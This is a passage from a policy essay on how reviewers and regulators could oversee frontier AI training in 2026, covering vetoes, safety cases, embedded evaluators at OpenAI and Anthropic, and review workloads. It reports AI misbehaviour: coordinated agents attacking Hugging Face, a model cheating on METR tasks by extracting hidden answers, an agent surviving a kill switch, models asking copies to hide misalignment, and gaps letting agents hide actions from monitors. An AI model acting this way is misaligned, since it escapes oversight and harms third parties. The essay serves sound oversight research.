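**Who may invoke the rule.** Junior staff are often the first to notice something odd, while the people who can stop a training run often have a launch date to meet. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the New York Times saw the messages.

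OpenAI's framework already allowed any employee to raise a concern, but that is much weaker than being able to stop a test. Guidelines that OpenAI published that September allow each senior leader who reviews a training run to veto it. The reviewers include the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a head or vice-president of research, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power is not limited to one level of management. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* had earlier proposed giving four groups a "big red button" that stops work at once in an emergency, citing the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise against the launch but not prevent it.

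If every employee could stop any run, some would stop harmless ones. A developer could limit the damage by making each stop last 24 hours, after which a committee would have to end or extend it and record its reasons. A reviewer should also ask how often employees have used this power. If nobody at a large developer has stopped a run in two years, either the runs were unusually free of trouble or the staff do not feel able to stop one.

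### What nobody can assess in advance

A reviewer cannot tell whether a safeguard will work against a capability that nobody has specified. If Northlake's filter detects requests about pathogens, she can measure how many it blocks, but not how it would perform on a new kind of danger, because neither she nor the filter's designers know what those requests would look like.

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues noted that developers did not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities, and they called for research into new techniques. thezvi has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines. He calls it "the enumeration pattern", in which a developer lists risks and answers each one but does not address any risk missing from the list.

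Safeguards differ in how much they depend on such a list. A filter has to detect the danger, while a sandbox restricts what a model can reach, whatever it tries to do. OpenAI's framework allows a developer's case to rest on the claim that a model cannot cause harm because it lacks the necessary access. For a model with no internet connection, no tools and no way to send messages, that claim covers many abilities nobody has named.

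But a sandbox is software, and a good enough hacker can find flaws in it. A reviewer can only test it against the best attackers available at the time. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends repeating these tests with partly trained versions of its newest models, and testing every service a model could access during training, even a stored copy of web pages. This makes the evidence more recent, but the next model could still be a better attacker than the one used in the test.

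### Accidents beyond the design basis

Nuclear regulators also prepare for accidents that a reactor's designers did not plan for. Engineers design a reactor to withstand a fixed set of accidents, known as its design basis. An accident beyond the design basis is more severe than these, or involves a combination of failures that the engineers left out. In 2011, the tsunami that hit the Fukushima plant in Japan was higher than the plant's designers had allowed for. It flooded the emergency generators, and the operator could no longer cool the reactors. American regulators then required operators to prepare for extreme external events that disable installed equipment, so plants keep portable pumps and generators.

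At the imaginary plant with two emergency cooling pumps, planners can prepare for the loss of both without predicting the cause. Whether a flood or a software fault stops the pumps, the staff must get water to the fuel. The engineers know how much heat the fuel gives off after the reactor shuts down, so they can calculate how much water it needs and how soon. A reviewer can then check that the portable pump is powerful enough and time the crew as they connect it.

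An AI developer could likewise plan around what its staff must be able to do, no matter what has gone wrong. Staff might have to halt a model, cut its connections, return to an earlier version and warn the people it has affected. OpenAI's September guidelines include plans for pausing runs and going back to an earlier version. A reviewer could time these steps as she would time the crew with the pump.

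The comparison is inexact in two ways. Physics limits how much heat the fuel can produce, but AI developers have no similar limit on what an unforeseen capability might do. A reviewer can therefore confirm that the portable pump is large enough, but not that a developer's emergency measures are sufficient. An AI agent might also work around an attempt to stop it, which nuclear fuel does not do. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after more than three years there, cites an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He argues that AI companies have far less redundancy than nuclear plants, even though he thinks an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown.

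Developers could copy the redundancy even without knowing the worst case. They could have two separate ways to stop a model, with no software in common. At least one would be out of the model's reach, such as a switch that cuts the power.

### Defining the next threshold early

In early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to define the next level of dangerous ability before its models reached the current one. A developer that keeps such a promise always has at least one threshold that its models have not reached, and it sets that threshold before knowing which products the threshold would delay. If Northlake set the dangerous level only after a model scored 60, it would have a strong commercial reason to choose 65.

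It is not obvious that Anthropic kept the promise. It published sketches of the arguments it might make for models at ASL-4, a level on its scale that none of its models had reached at the time. The sketches describe a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might also be able to underperform deliberately in tests or undermine monitoring. Anthropic was thinking ahead and let outsiders criticise its reasoning, but the sketches are poor evidence that it kept the promise because they do not set a threshold or commit the company to any safeguards.

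OpenAI defined thresholds for its next capability level, Critical, in advance, but did not decide which safeguards would be enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the company's framework dated from 2023, and that by August 2026 its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds it had imagined then.

It can be reasonable for a plan to leave some details open. Buhl and colleagues warn that very specific promises may not suit more capable systems, because people understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing fast. A rule written in 2023 for guarding a 2026 model might have required the wrong equipment. They suggest that the developer promise a result, such as keeping the risk below a stated level, and later use a safety case to show that it has achieved that result. The developer could still set the threshold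 and the result early, and leave only the method for later.

OpenAI proposed a variant on 1 December 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass each set limit. At the first limit, developers would mainly have to prove that people can still monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that this gets harder as models improve. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

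The proposal would base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Because perplexity is a general measure, a limit could make a developer stop and check before an unforeseen capability appeared. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could gain a dangerous ability in a new way and stay below the limit. He also accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI calculated its own with internal code, and outsiders cannot check them.

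### Forecasting capability before training

If a developer could predict a model's capabilities, it could have its plan reviewed before training the model. Caputo explains that this is partly possible because a model's errors in predicting text fall at a fairly regular rate as developers add data and computation to its main training. Better text prediction also correlates reasonably well with better performance on practical tasks. Yet models occasionally show abilities that nobody predicted, so these forecasts can indicate how much a model will improve overall but are a poor guide to which new skills it will gain.

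Forecasts are therefore most useful for predicting increases in a known capability, but they can also reveal some surprises. Suppose Northlake writes down before training that a model will score between 45 and 55 on the hacking test. If it scores 53, training can continue. If it scores 70, something has happened that Northlake did not understand, and the reviewer could require a pause until Northlake can explain the score. A score of 30 would need explaining too, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

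The reviewer can also check Northlake's past forecasts. If Northlake claimed to be 90% sure of each range and only 12 of its last 20 results fell inside, its ranges are too narrow and it needs a larger safety margin. This check works only for abilities that Northlake measures. An agent that learned to send hidden messages might still score as Northlake expected on every test.

Smaller training runs can also provide evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. A bad result in a small run is a good reason to stop, but a good result is less informative because some abilities may appear only in the large run.

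A developer can also avoid relying on a forecast by assuming that new models may be dangerous. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. Under that assumption, it would not matter if a test missed a model crossing the High threshold. But the safeguards would cover only what the plan specifies for that level.

### A new safety case at each stage

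In 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote mainly about safety cases for deciding whether to release a model. They mentioned that a case could also inform the decision to start training, and that in some industries the operator writes the first case before building the system and keeps revising it. Under their approach, the system counts as unsafe until the developer gives convincing reasons that it is safe. The developer therefore has to show why it can continue, and a reviewer does not have to prove that a new capability exists.

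Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extended the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and describes full safety cases as something the company is working towards.

The documents cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the sandbox contains it and how staff monitor it. Another member of staff then writes a dissent that looks for holes in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the argument if someone later finds a problem that could undermine it, such as a new security flaw. The guidelines also ask developers to track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and to set levels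 at which this recognition blocks further training.

According to The Indian Express, the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or public use of the finished model. OpenAI's November post on managing frontier AI risk goes further and sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

OpenAI admits in the guidelines that its cases will struggle to match the rigour of those in the nuclear and aviation industries because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This gives premise 5 some support. If every level brings complications that nobody saw at the level below, a case written for one level cannot cover the next.

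That is a good argument against approving a plan once for several years. It is a weaker argument against requiring a new safety case at each stage, because the developer can study the complications of the current level before moving on. The reviewer then has to judge an existing model and one further step. But that step may itself produce the new level, so the developer has to finish the case before the capabilities it most needs to cover have appeared.

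Shorter steps reduce this problem. If Northlake divided a training run into four parts and updated its safety case after each, an unforeseen capability could develop for only a quarter of the run before someone looked for it. Northlake would need four reviews instead of one, and capabilities could still jump suddenly within a quarter. thezvi thinks that following all of OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

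### Two abilities from 2026

Critical cyber capability and coordination among hundreds of agents both became urgent in 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had named only the first.

A reviewer who read the framework in 2025 could have assessed much of what it said about hacking, including whether the Critical threshold was in the right place and whether OpenAI's tests would detect a model that reached it. OpenAI had a chance to practise in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology. OpenAI says it responded by strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and bringing in outside experts, and that it applied the same approach to Astra.

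A reviewer in 2025 could also have found two weaknesses in OpenAI's framework without seeing Astra. OpenAI had not specified the safeguards for Critical models, and it was unclear what should happen when tests could neither confirm nor exclude a Critical level. When this happened with Astra in August 2026, OpenAI slowed development, as Axios reported, and some of Astra's training continued under stricter security. OpenAI could argue that the framework's duty to halt had not yet begun, because it did not confirm the Critical level until September. The reviewer could have asked whether the duty began at confirmation or as soon as a Critical level could not be excluded, and OpenAI could have answered before the question affected one of its models.

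Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack, and the framework had no category for this. Two of its research categories came closest. One covered a model that undermines its safeguards, for example by colluding with the models that oversee it, and the other covered a model that carries out a long attack without human direction. A developer could have studied both thoroughly by testing one agent at a time. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework applies to models in external use, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

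So nobody could have used the framework in 2025 to judge how well OpenAI's safeguards would hold against a coordinated group. A reviewer could still have asked which tests nobody was monitoring. Before the attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The two employees who wrote to executives had seen this kind of gap without having to predict what the agents would do.

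The right question is easy to pick out afterwards. A real reviewer would have had dozens of questions and might have ranked this one low. Monitoring might also have been less effective than it now seems, because a system that examines each agent separately could classify every message as harmless and miss what the group was doing.

Premise 5 is therefore false for Critical cyber capability and partly true for coordination. The reviewer could have assessed OpenAI's chances of noticing coordination, though not the safeguards against it. When a model reaches a known capability by a new route, her main task is to ask how the developer would find out that a test had stopped working. When a model has more of a known capability, she needs little beyond the test and a sensible margin.

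### Testing the procedures

A reviewer who examines procedures because she cannot examine the capability may approve procedures that are followed only on paper. Robinson's resignation gives this objection some weight. He wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames the company's culture and its rush from one launch to the next. He does not think new rules would be enough. The Geismar plant's records listed a safeguard that staff had never put in place on one of the two reboilers, and a reviewer who read only the records would have approved it.

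But a reviewer can both read a procedure and test it. She could give the developer's staff the logs of an incident at another company, with the ending removed, and see whether they find what went wrong. OpenAI ran a similar but easier test when it replayed the July attack through its new monitoring system, because it already knew what it was looking for.

She could also run an unannounced test. With the developer's permission, an outside team could train a model to hide coded messages in its work and put it among the models awaiting tests, without telling the staff who do the testing. Or she could trigger a false alert the night before a launch and measure how long it took someone to stop the run. The alert would test the culture Robinson complains about, because the person on call would have to choose between following the rule and meeting the launch date.

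Such tests need many repetitions to say much. If the staff detect each planted surprise independently and miss a share *p* of them, the chance that they find all of *k* surprises is:

(1 − *p*)^*k*

Even if they find all 10, the reviewer cannot rule out with 95% confidence that they miss about a quarter of such surprises, because with a 26% miss rate they would still find all 10 about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). After 30 successes in a row, the miss rate that the reviewer cannot rule out falls to just under 10%. Outside assessors could run such tests more often than a visiting regulator. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes assessors who began work at OpenAI in November to complement its safety cases.

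Even 30 successes would cover only surprises that people had thought of. A planted message code may be much easier to find than a real ability that no human has imagined, so the results are weaker evidence about the search than about the response. This is less of a problem for the false alert. OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires staff to stop the run whenever they cannot explain an alert, so they face the same decision whether the cause is a planted test or an ability nobody has seen before.

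## Whether reviewers can finish before the next model

A review can affect a release only if reviewers finish it in time. That depends on the review duration, which changing the review interval cannot shorten. At OpenAI's average pace, a reviewer who starts on the day of one main release has about two months to finish before the next.

### How long outside testers have taken

Most of the evidence comes from outside testers who work with developers by agreement. METR's publication dates give some idea of the pace:

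| What METR reviewed | Published | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 13 days before the public release |
| Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days after the date of the report |
| The section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | 5 November 2026 | 16 weeks after 15 July, the date of the models it assessed |
| Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 28 October 2025 | At least eight weeks after the release of Opus 4.1 |

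METR finished testing GPT-5.6 Sol before the release, but its reviews of Anthropic's written arguments took weeks or months to appear. For the Sol test, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. Written arguments can also change during a review, as when Anthropic sent METR (2026) a revised report on Opus 4.6 on 3 March and METR had to review both versions.

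A late review is still useful if the safety argument it examines also covers later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a report in which Anthropic claimed that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope.

Public accounts of other tests describe what access testers had more often than how many days they had. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final launch candidates. It had worked with METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage that also used pre-release checkpoints.

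Reviewers can reverse a finding when they have more time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the American government's testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws. After further work, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. The centre had early access to the product, but it attacked the released version.

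### What the testers could not check

More time would not have solved every problem. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

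Other findings relied on the developer's assurances. In November 2025, METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to automate AI research or to keep itself running outside human control. METR based this partly on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including one that the company had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR also did not assess the model's alignment, or whether it pursues what its developers intend.

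METR extended its judgement to models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months, assuming progress stayed on trend. OpenAI released its next main model 22 days later, so a review of one model may be useful for judging the next only if it includes such a forecast. METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computation could make the forecast wrong.

By June 2026, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol misbehaving, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. But METR's more basic worry was that a later model that seemed to misbehave less often might only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thought ordinary pre-release tests couldn't settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

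### Regulators' staff and powers

The European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal powers but few people to use them. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that it employs about 145 people, an estimated 35 of whom supervise the most powerful models. It adds that the work will probably require more than 150. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes 38 people as additional staff. That could mean the office has about twice as many people for this work, but the figures are close enough that they may describe the same team.

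Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and, if their answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. It sent its first formal requests that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the European Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

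The American centre that tested ChatGPT Agent is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its assessments. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, and developers have credited it with finding several vulnerabilities in their reports on recent models. Neither body can compel a developer to do anything.

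The American centre can still do useful work through agreements with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of the assessments it no longer publishes.

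### The workload

A simple rule from the study of queues, known as Little's law, gives the average number of reviews in progress:

reviews under way = reviews arriving per year × years per review

Suppose six developers each release six models a year and each release needs a review, for a total of 36 reviews a year. These figures are only illustrative. The three durations in the table are the US time limit for licensing a new nuclear reactor, the length of Apollo Research's planned stay at OpenAI, and the length of METR's shorter stays inside AI companies.

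| Review duration | Reviews under way | New models from the same developer during one review |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 36 × 1.5 = 54 | 9 |
| 4 months | 36 × 1/3 = 12 | 2 |
| 3 weeks | 36 × 3/52 ≈ 2 | None |

Hiring more people would let a regulator run all 54 of the long reviews at once, but nine newer models would still come out before each review ended. Only the three-week review finishes before the next release.

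Faster reviews need fewer staff only if the reviewers do less work on each model. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months. Thirty-six reviews of that size each year would take 864 person-months, or 72 people working full time. A regulator could finish each review in three weeks by assigning 35 people to it, but with about two reviews under way at once, it would still need about 72 people.

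With 35 people, the AI Office could complete about half of these reviews. The backlog would grow by about 18 reviews a year, and Little's law would no longer apply, because it holds only when reviews are completed as fast as they arrive.

Reviewing only material changes would reduce the number of reviewers needed. Cheaper or faster models have made up roughly three in eight of OpenAI's releases since July 2026. If that share of the 36 releases a year needed no full review, 22 or 23 would remain, enough work for 45 people. If only one release in three were material, 24 people could do the 12 reviews a year. Someone would have to check that the other 24 releases were minor, but at two weeks each that would add only about one full-time post.

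These savings depend on classifying releases correctly and on releases arriving evenly, which they often do not. If Google's three Gemini 4 releases of November 2026 had all been material, they would have needed 18 reviewers at the same time.

### Inspectors who stay

A regulator could also keep inspectors inside the company instead of opening a new file for each model. The NRC has resident inspectors at American nuclear plants who read maintenance records and watch tests. At the imaginary plant with the slower cooling pump, a resident inspector could time the pump during its first test instead of waiting for the operator's report.

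Bank regulators use a similar method. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic, et l’entreprise ne pourra pas les* reports that Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model for AI, because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider and examiners on its premises can spot dangerous decisions in time. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank does not choose them.

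Under continuous supervision, staffing depends mainly on the number of companies, however many models they release. Supervising six developers with teams of six would take 36 people, about as many as the AI Office has assigned to the most powerful models. Teams of 15 to 20, the size of the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would take 90 to 120 people.

Inspectors who already know the company can also start work before a model is finished. They might know which tests went badly, which alerts staff ignored and which promises in the safety plan the company isn't keeping. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about unmonitored tests before the Hugging Face attack had this kind of knowledge.

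A periodic review of the whole company is a compromise between the two approaches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases, so it could cover models that only staff used. However, METR needed each company's approval to disclose non-public information.

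### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both started with small trials of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the developer. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents and published the findings in March 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to do the same at OpenAI.

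The OpenAI exercise found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. The summary described the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the visit, which shows that slow publication can leave even an on-site review out of date.

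Anthropic announced a longer arrangement on 15 October 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

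Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is working at that level on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. thezvi quotes their terms at length:

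| Organisation | What it will examine | Time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a wider test of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
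| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

Such a contract can leave much to the company's discretion, as Apollo's does. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence that supports its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redaction affects those conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI may also withhold information because of security,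 intellectual property or technical difficulty.

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics think the agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told WXPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report that a manager had ignored an alert.

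thezvi also criticises the scope of the work, pointing out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but its first assessment covers a single training run. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

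OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the work to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements may well satisfy the accord, but they do not give assessors employee-like access, because an employee can speak to colleagues without asking the company first.

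### Using AI to review AI

Reviewers could get through more material if AI did some of the reading. METR used an automated monitor to look for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and corrected the clear cases by hand. A regulator could use similar tools to compare a new model report with the previous one, or to search an agent's logs for actions that break the safety plan.

The reviewer's tool may have the same faults as the model under review, especially if both come from the same developer. Suppose that two checks each miss a share *p* of dangerous actions, and that their errors have a correlation of *r*. The share that both miss is:

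*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each of two checks misses 10% of problems and their errors are unrelated, 1% of problems get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. If the errors match exactly, 10% do, because the second check catches nothing the first missed.

A model might also try to influence the tool. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misalignment. A reviewer who used a copy of the same model would rely on it to ignore such instructions. Using another developer's model would help, although models with similar training data may still share blind spots. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the logs without the tool, and plant known faults to see how many the tool finds.

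None of this helps if the logs are incomplete. METR and Redwood found a flaw at OpenAI that could have kept actions out of the monitoring records. A person or an AI tool reviewing those records would then have missed them.

### Dependence, independence and power

Embedded evaluators need a company's permission to work inside it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access to models and free tokens to run them. METR also raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it probably depends on AI companies more for access than for money. It cannot study an unreleased model if the developer refuses, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. An evaluator that harshly criticises one company may worry that other companies will refuse it access.

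The confidentiality terms add to this problem. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

People who share an office with a company's staff for months can also start to adopt their assumptions. Regulators can reduce this risk by rotating inspectors, but they then lose people who know the site well. Anthropic's arrangement instead prevents METR staff who work with the company on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work. Financial ties would be harder to manage. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have declined, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good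 terms with it.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that reviewers with employee-level access also get an employee-level volume of documents, and that a small team will spend most of its time keeping up. His claim comes from what he has seen in security audits, and nobody has yet measured this at an AI company. His advice to treat the arrangement as a pilot seems right, because the team has to choose which documents not to read.

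Neither the embedded evaluators nor the government testing centres can stop a release. The evaluators can publish, which may embarrass a company into waiting, but only if the report comes out before the launch. Transformer reports that the American centre appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked it with export controls, but that the test seems to have had little influence on the decision. The government had capable testers and the power to block a model, but no reliable way to make the testing inform its decisions.

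The NRC's resident inspectors report to an agency that can order a reactor to shut down. An equivalent for AI would probably require legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists embedded evaluators among five principles for such a law. The European Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model under the AI Act, but the AI Office may not receive the full model report until three weeks after release. If the law required embedded evaluators to report serious findings to the office within a day, and barred companies from forbidding this by contract, the office could act on them before the model came out.

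## Slowing releases to fit the review

The argument from speed is about whether reviews can keep up with AI development, whose pace it treats as fixed. In nuclear power, developers wait for the review to finish. Southern Nuclear, for example, waited almost four years for its Vogtle licences. If governments made AI developers wait too, whether frontier models change materially within months (premise 2) would depend on the law as well as the technology.

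Many people who build AI want something like this. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a 2026 open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which halts progress and resumes it later. Pacing means choosing a speed, and slowing down when institutions cannot cope. He complains that nobody knows how it would work in practice.

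### How much slower

Developers could release AI models slowly enough for reviewers to keep up and still move faster than the nuclear power industry. In the earlier illustration, six developers each released a model every two months, and each model took six people four months to review, which required 72 full-time reviewers. If each developer released a model every four months, 36 reviewers would be enough, and each review would end as the developer's next model arrived. The EU's AI Office already has about that many people supervising the most powerful models.

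This calculation leaves out the research developers do while they wait. If that research continues at full speed, each new model will differ more from the last. With a doubling time of four months, the length of task a model can complete grows by a factor of about 1.4 in two months and 2 in four. Reviewers would have more time for each model but a larger change to assess.

A model awaiting review is also more dangerous than a reactor awaiting review, which has no fuel in it. Company staff can use the model as soon as its training ends, even if the public has to wait for months. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so a delay before public release would not have prevented the attack. A government that wants to delay models has to decide whether the delay comes before training, internal deployment, public release or the use of one model to build the next.

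### Amodei's three essays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved towards supporting earlier waits for review during 2026. In June, he called for American rules modelled on those for aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of training computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

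Until then, Amodei had mainly supported transparency laws. He thought rules written before anyone knew what form the risks would take might create pointless paperwork and miss the worst dangers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should also improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about these dangers from the weak models available then. Now that they had current models to study, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

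Amodei's November essay added legal principles under which companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or deploy one internally, and the government could block either step or a public release. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that he also wants a qualified agency to set capability thresholds. A developer could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He gave no values for the thresholds.

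thezvi supports the risk assessments but doubts that they would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He points out that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another for its own use. A developer could similarly write an assessment that satisfies the law and tells reviewers little.

### Waiting before building the next model

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns recursive self-improvement. A developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod that slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

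Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical developer, finishes training flagship B on 1 April. Under a 90-day wait, its researchers cannot use B to help build flagship C until 30 June, so they keep using flagship A. Northlake can still release B to the public on 15 May if it meets the other rules. The public would then have B for six weeks before Northlake could use it to build C. AI Futures sees this as an advantage, because society would encounter a model before developers used it to speed up research.

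A 90-day wait is long enough for a three-week review, but not for a four-month one like Apollo Research's at OpenAI. Because the wait ends on a fixed date unless the agency acts, it could also expire before an overstretched agency had finished, as could a notice period with a right to object.

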